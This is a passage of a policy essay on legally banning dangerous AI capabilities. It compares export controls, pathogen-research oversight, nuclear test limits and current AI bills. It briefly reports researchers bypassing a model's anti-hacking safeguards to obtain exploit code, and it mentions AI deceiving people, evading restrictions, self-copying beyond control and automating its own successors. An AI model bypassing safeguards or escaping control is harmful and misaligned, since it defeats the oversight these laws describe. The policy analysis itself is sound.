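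Nvidia broke no law with either design, and a limit that companies obey exactly still partly works. But the limits covered only some of the properties that make a chip useful for AI. A developer facing a limit on training compute could likewise stay just below it and improve the model through post-training. A regulator therefore needs the power to change a proxy threshold quickly, and it has less time to do so with models than with chips. When BIS tightened its rules, Nvidia could still hold back unsold chips, but once a model is published, anyone can copy it.

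BIS can act faster, without public rule-making, by sending a single company an "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for a particular product, customer or use. BIS used one to restrict the A100 about six weeks before the 2022 rule, and the government told Nvidia directly about the H20. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes such letters as fairly regular in the chip trade and often a first step towards a public rule.

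### The 2025 control on model weights

The Biden administration applied a proxy threshold to models in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations on the control list, and companies would have needed a licence to send them to much of the world. The rule did not cover published weights, or the weights of unpublished models weaker than the best published one.

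Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that the administration promised a replacement but did not say what form it would take. In August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security still listed model weights in its official definitions, with a reference to the abandoned control.

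Like any compute limit, the rule avoided uncertain results because it did not depend on what the model could do. It also left developers free to train such a model, use it in the United States and let foreign customers send it questions over the internet.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The next American control on models applied to two named products and set no threshold. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either version, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according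 to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no details of the concern. The government and outside groups had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before its release, but Amazon researchers later found a way around them.

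The two sides gave very different accounts of how serious this was. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the bypass could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it had compared so that others could check its claim, while the letter offered nothing comparable.

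On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his finding that suitable safeguards were now in place. Anthropic also trained a new filter for Fable 5 that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also refused harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities early access to future models for testing.

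The government accepted a better filter around the same model. The filter would not have remedied a violation of a capability ban, because the model could still do everything it could do on June 9.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as new because it controlled a model itself, not just its weights or source code, and treated remote access as an export. BIS had said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no source code or technology.

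Rozenshtein argues that the weights are the easiest part of a model to regulate as technology, but a customer who sends a question over the internet never receives them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the reply that competitors can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers. It compares this to reconstructing source code from a finished program, which is possible but laborious, and notes that the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States excludes finished programs. The government's better argument may be that some answers are controlled information, such as those that help build a restricted product. That argument would more easily justify blocking those answers than blocking every foreigner from the whole model.

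Congress also seems to have thought the Commerce Department lacked the power. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. After the order, a customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to the department to ask what standard it had applied, whether other models had the same ability, what would get the order lifted, and whether it had followed the statute's process for consulting other agencies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House hearing that no such review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

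Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, makes the broadest criticism. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary system for testing new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the order against Anthropic turned this into licensing in practice, because every other developer now knew what could happen if it refused a request. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had still not published the framework, so it was unclear which models it covered. He accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts.

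The letter lacked standards, but its approach to timing is worth copying. Anthropic did not owe penalties for letting foreigners use the models between June 9 and June 12, because its duty began when the letter arrived. Under a capability ban, the regulator could likewise tell the developer that it was treating a model as banned, state the evidence and explain how to challenge the finding. From then on, the developer would be strictly liable for using or sharing the model. This would give developers fair notice, but it depends on the regulator finding out about the capability in time, so developers would still need a separate duty to test and report.

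### China's draft list

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has also proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not foreigners' access to it through websites, apps or programming interfaces, which is the kind of use that the Anthropic order cut off.

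Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the list is final, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). Registration is a sensible temporary rule for products of uncertain status because the authority learns about them before anyone has decided whether they need a licence. An AI regulator could require advance registration of large training runs while it decides on its thresholds.

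### Controlling transfer but not creation

An export licence is permission to hand something over. The June order did not require Anthropic to delete its model, keep American employees away from it or stop training the next one. The order therefore did almost nothing to reduce any risk that the model would escape during testing or that someone at the company would misuse it.

Chip controls affect creation only by making training harder in other countries, and their effect is disputed. A commentary in Lawfare calls them a cautionary tale because Chinese developers narrowed the gap during three years of restrictions. It cites Chinese models' 61% share of the use of leading models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models. But that figure partly reflects low prices, and nobody knows how capable those models would have been without the controls.

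It is also unclear who the exporter is when a model gives a foreign user controlled information. Just Security treats this as a basic unsettled question, because liability falls on whoever is responsible for the export. Possible exporters include the developer, the company running the model and the user who asked. A capability ban avoids this problem if it makes the developer liable for the finished model, but it returns once other companies modify or host the model.

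Publication is the largest gap, because US export rules generally do not cover published technology and software, and both the 2025 rule and the Chinese draft exempt models that are already public. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work at certain chokepoints after publication. Exempting what is already public makes sense for a rule about transfer, since foreigners can get it anyway. A capability ban with the same exemption would reward developers for publishing dangerous models before anyone had tested them, so the law would have to require permission before publication.

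## Pathogen research and nuclear tests: rules for experiments with uncertain results

Export licences control what happens to a product after it is made. American policy on pathogen research applies earlier, to experiments that might make a virus or bacterium more dangerous. Researchers do these experiments to learn, for example, which mutations could start a pandemic, but they can't be sure beforehand what an altered virus will do. Nuclear weapons designers had a similar problem after a 1974 treaty limited the size of test explosions, because a bomb can be more powerful than predicted. The pathogen rules are based on the researcher's forecast of what an experiment will produce. The parties to the treaty agreed to tolerate a few explosions slightly over the limit.

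### What experts would expect

In 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza and two coronaviruses more transmissible or more harmful. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 18 affected projects, seven of which later received exemptions. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* in January 2017. It described how agencies could end the pause, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then set up a review.

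HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) required funding agencies to refer a proposal to the department if the research was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This is a pathogen that someone has made more transmissible or more virulent, and that is likely to spread widely and cause serious disease in people.

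HHS never defined "reasonably anticipated". GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) that agencies could therefore interpret the phrase subjectively and inconsistently, so HHS could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should. GAO reported that HHS had reviewed only three by September 2022. There may have been very few such experiments, or the funding agencies may seldom have thought that one qualified.

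The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defines a result as reasonably anticipated if people with the relevant expertise would generally expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". Results that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count. Under separate U.S. government guidance, the likelihood need not exceed 50%. An experiment that will most likely weaken a pandemic influenza virus still needs review if experts believe it could make the virus more transmissible.

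This is a much lower threshold than the "high probability" in the export rules, and it suits decisions about whether to start an experiment. But the government gave no figure, so two experts could agree that the chance of a dangerous result was 3% but disagree about whether that was trivial.

Under the 2024 policy, the researcher assessed the experiment first, then a committee at the research institution, and then the funding agency. For the most dangerous category, the agency's parent department also had to convene a panel. Researchers had to consider what other experts would probably expect, though they did not have to poll their colleagues. They could not excuse themselves by saying they had never thought about the danger.

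If a dangerous result appeared unexpectedly, the researcher had to stop, notify the institution and the funding agency, and wait for a review. The 2017 framework had no such general duty.

### Mousepox and the Boston coronavirus

In 2001 Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues in Australia published an experiment with mousepox, a relative of smallpox that does not infect people. They wanted to control mouse plagues with a virus that made mice infertile by provoking an immune reaction to their own eggs. To strengthen that reaction, they added a mouse gene for interleukin-4, a protein that stimulates antibody production. The altered virus suppressed another part of the immune system. It killed mice of a strain that normally resists mousepox, and about half of the vaccinated mice.

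The result surprised the team, but two other Australian scientists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued later that year that it could have been predicted. Ramshaw himself had co-written a 1996 paper showing that the same gene worsened infections with vaccinia, another poxvirus. The evidence for a "non-trivial likelihood" was therefore already in print, although Müllbacher and Lobigs wrote after the result was known. A regulator can reduce hindsight bias by asking independent experts to forecast the result before the experiment begins.

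The 2017 framework would not have covered this work even if everyone had foreseen the result, because mousepox is harmless to people. The danger was that someone might try the same change in smallpox.

Researchers at Boston University caused a different dispute in October 2022. They wanted to know why the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus was milder than the original strain, so they put Omicron's spike protein, which attaches the virus to cells, on the original virus. They then infected mice engineered to carry the human receptor for the virus. The hybrid killed 80% of them, compared with 100% for the original strain and none for Omicron. The team concluded that mutations outside the spike were largely responsible for Omicron's mildness.

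The university denied that it had enhanced anything, because the hybrid was less lethal than the original strain. Critics compared it with Omicron, the variant then in circulation, and saw a large increase in lethality. Emily Erbelding, an official at the institute that funds most federal research on infectious diseases, told the news site STAT that the university's grant applications had not described the experiment. The university replied that its own biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work, and that it had paid for the experiment itself and used federal money only for tools and techniques. A funding agency can't decide whether an experiment needs review if it doesn't know about the experiment.

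The 2024 guidance settled the argument about what to compare by listing, as an example for review, any hybrid of two potential pandemic pathogens that could be more transmissible or virulent than at least one of them. But it also warned that greater virulence in mice with the human receptor does not necessarily mean greater virulence in people. An AI law that bans a large increase in hacking ability also has to specify whether the increase is measured against the developer's last model or the best model already available, and which tests count as evidence.

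### From the 2025 order to the present policy

On May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a new policy within 120 days. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) describe the 2024 policy as introduced and then quickly rescinded. Its replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), did not appear until July 20, 2026.

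The new policy bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could also significantly harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, weakening a vaccine's protection, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The policy covers agents that harm animals or plants as well as people, so it could apply to the mousepox experiment.

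Its three terms closely match the three AI developers described at the start. "Seeks" covers the developer that wanted the result, "substantial risk" covers the one that expected it and went ahead, and "achieves" covers the one that was honestly surprised. Under "achieves", a developer is therefore liable for the result even if it was not at fault.

However, the penalty for an unexpected dangerous result depends on what the laboratory does next. It must stop at once and notify its institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. If the researcher and the institution fail to "recognize and report" the result, they can lose their current federal funding and their eligibility for more for up to five years. A laboratory therefore has to look for dangerous results as well as report them. For the reasons given in the discussion of self-reporting, an AI law should expressly promise leniency for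 reporting on time, which this policy does not.

| | 2017 framework | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needs review | Enhanced pandemic pathogen "reasonably anticipated", undefined | Same phrase, defined as a non-trivial likelihood | Listed outcome has a non-trivial likelihood |
| Banned from funding | Nothing automatically | Nothing automatically | Outcome sought, achieved or at substantial risk |
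| Who judges first | Funding agency | Researcher | Researcher, in a signed statement |
| Outside the funding agency | Department gives non-binding advice | Department panel makes recommendations | One independent body makes recommendations |
| After an unexpected result | Department may ask to hear of it | Stop, notify, await review | Stop, notify within 24 hours |

The policy does not define "substantial risk", so researchers cannot tell where work that needs review becomes work that is banned. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long favoured tighter rules, said the policy could be too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The same article reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad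 categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

The independent body may audit up to 25% of researchers' statements that their work carries no such risk, a provision worth copying. Random audits could also cover forecasts of no increase in pollution, like the one that exempted the Monroe power station from monitoring.

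The policy's main sanction, the loss of federal grants, would have little effect on large AI developers because they do not depend on research grants. Extending the policy to privately funded research would take new regulations or a new statute, according to RAND's *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on July 3, 1974. It prohibited underground nuclear weapons tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries could accept this fairly easily because, according to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), they had largely finished developing their most powerful warheads by the early 1970s. A limit on the most capable AI models would be harder to agree on, because those are the models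 developers most want to build.

Soviet negotiators raised the problem of predicting a test's yield. The Nuclear Museum gives the example of a weapon that physical models predict will yield 145 kilotons but that turns out to be more powerful. The two governments discussed this in autumn 1974 and spring 1976 and recorded an understanding, which FAS reproduces. Both would make every effort to comply fully, but they recognised that technical uncertainty could lead to breaches. They agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, but would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations about them.

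The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed how large a "slight" breach could be, and the American government preferred to leave it undefined. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, Scowcroft instructed the US ambassador not to commit to any figure. The memorandum also allowed American tests to have design yields of up to the full 150 kilotons. Officials were to recommend ways of making overshoots less likely, but the policy required no margin below the limit. If designers' errors were as likely to be high as low, half of the tests planned at the limit would exceed it.

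### Measuring the other side's tests

Each country had to estimate the other's yields, mainly with seismometers. Seismologists used the formula m = a + b·log₁₀Y, where m is the magnitude of the seismic waves, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b depend on the rock. The United States knew a and b best for its own site in Nevada. But the rock deep beneath Nevada is hotter and absorbs more of the waves than the rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so an explosion in Kazakhstan had a higher measured magnitude than one of the same yield in Nevada.

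If b is 0.8 and the Soviet value of a is 0.3 higher than the American one, an analyst using the Nevada formula will overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.8), or about 2.4. A lawful 150-kiloton test would appear to be more than 350 kilotons.

From 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of a "likely violation" of the limit. Moscow denied it, and many seismologists thought the administration had not corrected enough for the difference in rock. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with compliance. It put the uncertainty in a single seismic estimate at about a factor of two. With an error that large, nobody could tell a slight breach from a serious one, or from no breach. METR's time horizon estimates have a similar error, which would cause the same problem for a capability limit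 that allowed small overshoots.

Better measurement ended most of the argument. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a test on site. They buried a cable near the bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it, which gave a more direct estimate of the yield. The treaty entered into force on December 11, 1990, more than 16 years after it was signed. A new protocol, also from 1990, allowed this method for any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, a third of the legal limit. An AI law could likewise require outside testing well before a developer expects its model to reach the banned level.

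### How much margin is enough?

A country or developer that wants to avoid a breach can aim below the limit. If actual yields vary around the predicted yield Y in a bell curve, with a standard deviation that is a fixed share s of Y, the chance of exceeding 150 kilotons is 1 − Φ((150/Y − 1)/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The table uses two invented values of s.

| Predicted yield | Chance of a breach if s is 10% | Chance of a breach if s is 30% |
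| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 kt | 50% | 50% |
| 145 kt | 37% | 45% |
| 129 kt | 5% | 29% |
| 115 kt | 0.1% | 16% |

How well a margin protects against a breach therefore depends on how accurately the designers estimate their error. With s at 10%, aiming for 129 kilotons reduces the chance of a breach to 5%, but if the true error is three times as large as they believe, the chance is 29%.

Predictions can also fail because nobody understands the physics. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had assumed that the more common one, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. Instead, it broke apart in the explosion and produced extra tritium, which fed the fusion reaction.

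With s at 10%, Bravo's yield would have been 15 standard deviations above the prediction, which is practically impossible under the formula. Designers would have had to aim for 60 kilotons to stay under 150 despite an error that large. Five weeks after Bravo, the Koon test in the same series produced 110 kilotons instead of the expected megaton, so even the same laboratories' recent errors poorly predicted the next one.

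Bravo's fallout reached inhabited islands that nobody had evacuated and a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and one died within months. Shifting winds contributed, but the planners had also based their precautions on a much smaller explosion.

### When a single overshoot is irreversible

The treaty could reasonably tolerate slight breaches because they did little harm. Weapons designers learn little more from an underground test of 155 kilotons than from one of 150, and the other side can respond if breaches become frequent. Allowing one or two breaches a year makes no sense for a virus that could start a pandemic, or for a model that could copy itself beyond its developer's control.

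Even a good margin is less reassuring when a single failure is enough to cause the harm. If each training run has a 1% chance of producing such a model and the runs are independent, 50 runs have a 39% chance of producing at least one. A regulator has to set the margin for all the runs it expects to approve, and adjust it as that number changes.

Margins also delay development. Under a ban on models with a time horizon above 40 hours, a developer allowing for a measurement error of a factor of 2.3 would have to stop at a measured 17 hours, giving up about four months of progress at the current rate. That loss seems modest if the limit marks a catastrophic ability, but it would be excessive if the limit was chosen mainly because it was easy to measure.

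In these cases, judging experiments by their forecast results works better than tolerating overshoots, because a regulator can refuse an experiment before anything dangerous exists. But forecasts can be wrong. The mousepox team missed a published warning, and the designers of the Bravo test missed a nuclear reaction. A duty to stop after a surprise helps only if the virus is still in the laboratory, or the model is still on the developer's secured computers. Precautions should therefore match the worst result that experts consider plausible, rather than the one they expect. For AI, that means protecting the weights and restricting access from the first snapshot, as if the model were already known to be illegal.

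The treaty's leniency can still help in setting penalties. A developer that kept a sensible margin, secured its model and reported a slight overshoot might owe no fine. But a capability ban should not let the developer keep using the model, even though the treaty let countries keep what they learned from oversized tests.

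## AI laws and bills: when each duty begins

The American pathogen policy requires researchers to assess an experiment before they start it. The AI laws passed so far require less of developers at that stage. They require notices, published plans and incident reports. A developer does not break them merely by producing a model with a dangerous capability, though bills in Washington and London would change that.

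### Laws already passed

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or of learning that it will. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10^25 operations knows before training starts that it will pass the threshold, so it may have to notify the Commission before the model exists.

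The developer does not have to wait for a reply. It must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. If it breaches these duties intentionally or negligently, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is greater.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Signatories choose in advance when they will run lighter tests, such as at a certain amount of training compute or when staff get wider access, and they make a full assessment before release. They also estimate when they will reach a higher level of risk and agree to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable. These commitments come close to a projection duty, except that the companies largely write their own criteria.

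California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500m. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report by the time they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

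A large developer can owe up to $1m for each violation of SB 53, including a failure to follow its own framework. A voluntary promise to pause training after a bad test result can therefore become a legal duty, which gives developers a reason to promise little. The maximum is far below the roughly $310m needed in the economic example.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced that ban with duties much like California's, but with only 72 hours to report an incident and penalties of up to $3m for repeat violations.

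None of the three developers described at the start would break these laws just by finishing a model that could hack into corporate networks, not even the one that trained its model to do so.

### The forecast California dropped

California once considered starting the duty much earlier. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, whose first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models with similar performance. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, after allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. Hazardous capabilities included helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties.

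A developer that could make this determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury and was then exempt from most other duties. A developer that could not make it could still train the model, but had to secure it, be able to shut it down, follow a written safety protocol and test the model after training. The determination therefore worked more like an emissions forecast that lets a power station avoid needing a permit than like the permit itself.

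Start-ups and open-source developers objected that nobody could rule out a capability in a model that did not exist yet. This objection was serious, because a developer training the largest model yet could almost never have ruled out a hazardous capability, so the forecast would mainly have exempted models weaker than existing ones. The same groups also objected that a wrong answer might lead to a perjury charge. That fear was somewhat exaggerated, because perjury requires a deliberate falsehood, and early versions of the bill excused a good-faith error if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped using the model.

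During the summer Wiener limited the bill to models that cost more than $100m to train and removed the determination. Anthropic argued that the state should focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes instead of enforcing detailed rules before any harm occurred. In August Wiener replaced the threat of perjury with civil liability for false statements and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. Developers would still have needed a safety protocol, security measures and a means of shutdown before training, but the assessment of dangerous capabilities moved to after training and before use.

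Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also has a compute threshold but mostly requires disclosure. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Newsom ordered officials to speed up another California law, which calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

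The objections to SB 1047 applied more to the certainty it required than to forecasting itself. A developer that cannot rule out a capability can still estimate its probability, such as 2% or 30%, but the bill treated both estimates the same.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence in the three weeks between announcing their bill and introducing it. Their first summary defined it as a system that could match or exceed human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* that under the September 23 text, a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks to qualify. Both versions also cover a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

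The later wording is narrower. Suppose a court accepts a list of 100 tasks, and a model beats people at 45, equals them at 20 and does worse at 35. The model matches or exceeds people at 65 tasks, arguably a broad range, but beats them at fewer than half. Under either wording, the answer depends on who chooses the tasks and on whether the model has to beat an average person or an expert.

A separate ban on "precursor" systems would probably apply much sooner. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, including inside a company. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by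 Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including a system's capacity to deceive people, modify its own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

The bill also has rules that do not depend on what a model can do. It would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The company would also have to submit a plan before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public.

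Criminal penalties, including up to 20 years in prison, apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. They would cover a developer that expected its next model to be able to break into networks and trained it anyway. A developer that honestly did not expect this ability would not be reckless when it finished training. But because the bill also bans possession, that defence would weaken as soon as a test revealed the ability. A developer needs time to report such a model and wait for instructions, so a ban on possession should state how long the developer may lawfully keep the model and under what security.

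### Other proposals

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on September 8, 2026. ControlAI wrote it with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The bill's definition, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, covers systems that can seriously damage national security through their ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The definition does not compare AI with human performance. The bill would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment. British courts generally presume that a crime requires a guilty mind unless Parliament has clearly excluded that requirement.

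Nobody can safely test whether a model can neutralise the authorities, so this definition would be hard to apply before a disaster. Enforcement would depend mainly on how the law treated precursors. ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* provides for monitoring and restricting AI systems as well as the central ban.

The bill is unlikely to pass. On the day it was introduced, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support it but was exploring narrower measures against threats to national security. Sobel argues that the bill will force ministers to confront the issue before Britain chairs the G20 next year. Sobel also belongs to a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians that supports binding rules for the most powerful AI.

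The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a bill from US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would regulate AI systems at release. Before releasing a system trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over its code, training data or weights if asked. The penalty would be at least $1m a day. A company that gained $2bn a year from an untested model would still profit after paying the minimum of $365m a year.

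S. 2938 would not ban any capability. The department would use the test results to plan permanent rules, which it would have to propose within 360 days of enactment. According to U.S. Congress materials on the bill, this planning would cover options as drastic as nationalisation if superintelligence seemed likely to arise. A wider package from the Office of Sen. Blackburn contains an evaluation programme with the same name, which would gather data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control.

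Representative Ted Lieu's proposed AI Kill Switch Act is named for another kind of safeguard, the ability to shut a system down. A regulator can check for that ability before training, as SB 1047 would have required, without knowing what the model will be able to do. But a developer can only shut down the copies it controls.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes the earliest limit. MIRI is a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Participating countries would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and restrict research that could make the limits ineffective. The upper limit is roughly a twentieth of the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI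 released in 2023. The restrictions could last for decades. MIRI argues that governments would need to respond even if the chance of extinction were only 10%.

| Law or proposal | When the main duty begins | What the developer must do | Fault | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | On reaching 10^25 operations, or learning that it will | Notify within two weeks, test, reduce risks | Intent or negligence | Up to 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is greater | In force, with fines possible since August |
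| SB 53 (California) | On starting to train a model above 10^26 | Publish a framework and reports, report incidents | None stated | Up to $1m per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much as in California | Much as in California | None stated | Up to $1m, then $3m | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 1047 (California), first version | Before training above 10^26 | Decide whether it can exclude hazardous capabilities | Reasonableness, with perjury for lying | Up to 10% of training cost, then 30% | Amended, then vetoed in 2024 |
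| Sanders–Casar bill | At 10^25 for the pause, or when a system has a banned characteristic | Stop, and later get a charter and approval | Recklessness is enough for a crime | Up to 20 years in prison | Introduced in September 2026 |
| Sobel's bill (UK) | On developing a banned system | Not develop, deploy or operate it | Guilty mind presumed | Fines or prison | Introduced in September 2026 without government support |
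| S. 2938 | Before releasing a model above 10^26 | Take part in federal testing | None stated | At least $1m a day | Introduced in September 2025 |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Before training above 10^24 | Not train the model | Left to national law | Left to national law | Proposal only |

The two US Senate bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first. According to Reason, Casar wants the next Congress to consider a "skinny bill" that deals only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI.

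### Arguments about definition and enforcement

A few years ago, hardly anyone had tried to draft a ban of this kind. *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* describes putting that question to between five and ten people, some of whom knew about policy. All of them said they had never thought about it. The bills now provide actual wording, and critics have raised many objections to it.

Reason argues that the Sanders and Casar bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, and the bill lists both abilities as precursors. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but a ban on any system with the capacity to deceive people could extend far beyond the largest models. If the sponsors want to halt current frontier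 development, the breadth of the list is not a mistake, but they should state that aim openly.

The phrase "greatly accelerate" is also hard to apply. Reason cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were recently improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. In ordinary English, a doubling is a great acceleration, but a defendant could reply that METR measured only one kind of task. The critic overstates the case in arguing that "automate" needs no adverb. A program that automates the search for a bug automates some AI research, but a court would probably require more than that before sending anyone to prison.

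A narrower bill could avoid part of this dispute by regulating how developers use AI, rather than whether a model could automate research. A company's logs can show whether it let a model design and train its successor without human approval at each step. The law would have to distinguish this from ordinary programming help, but a developer would at least know when it was about to break the rule.

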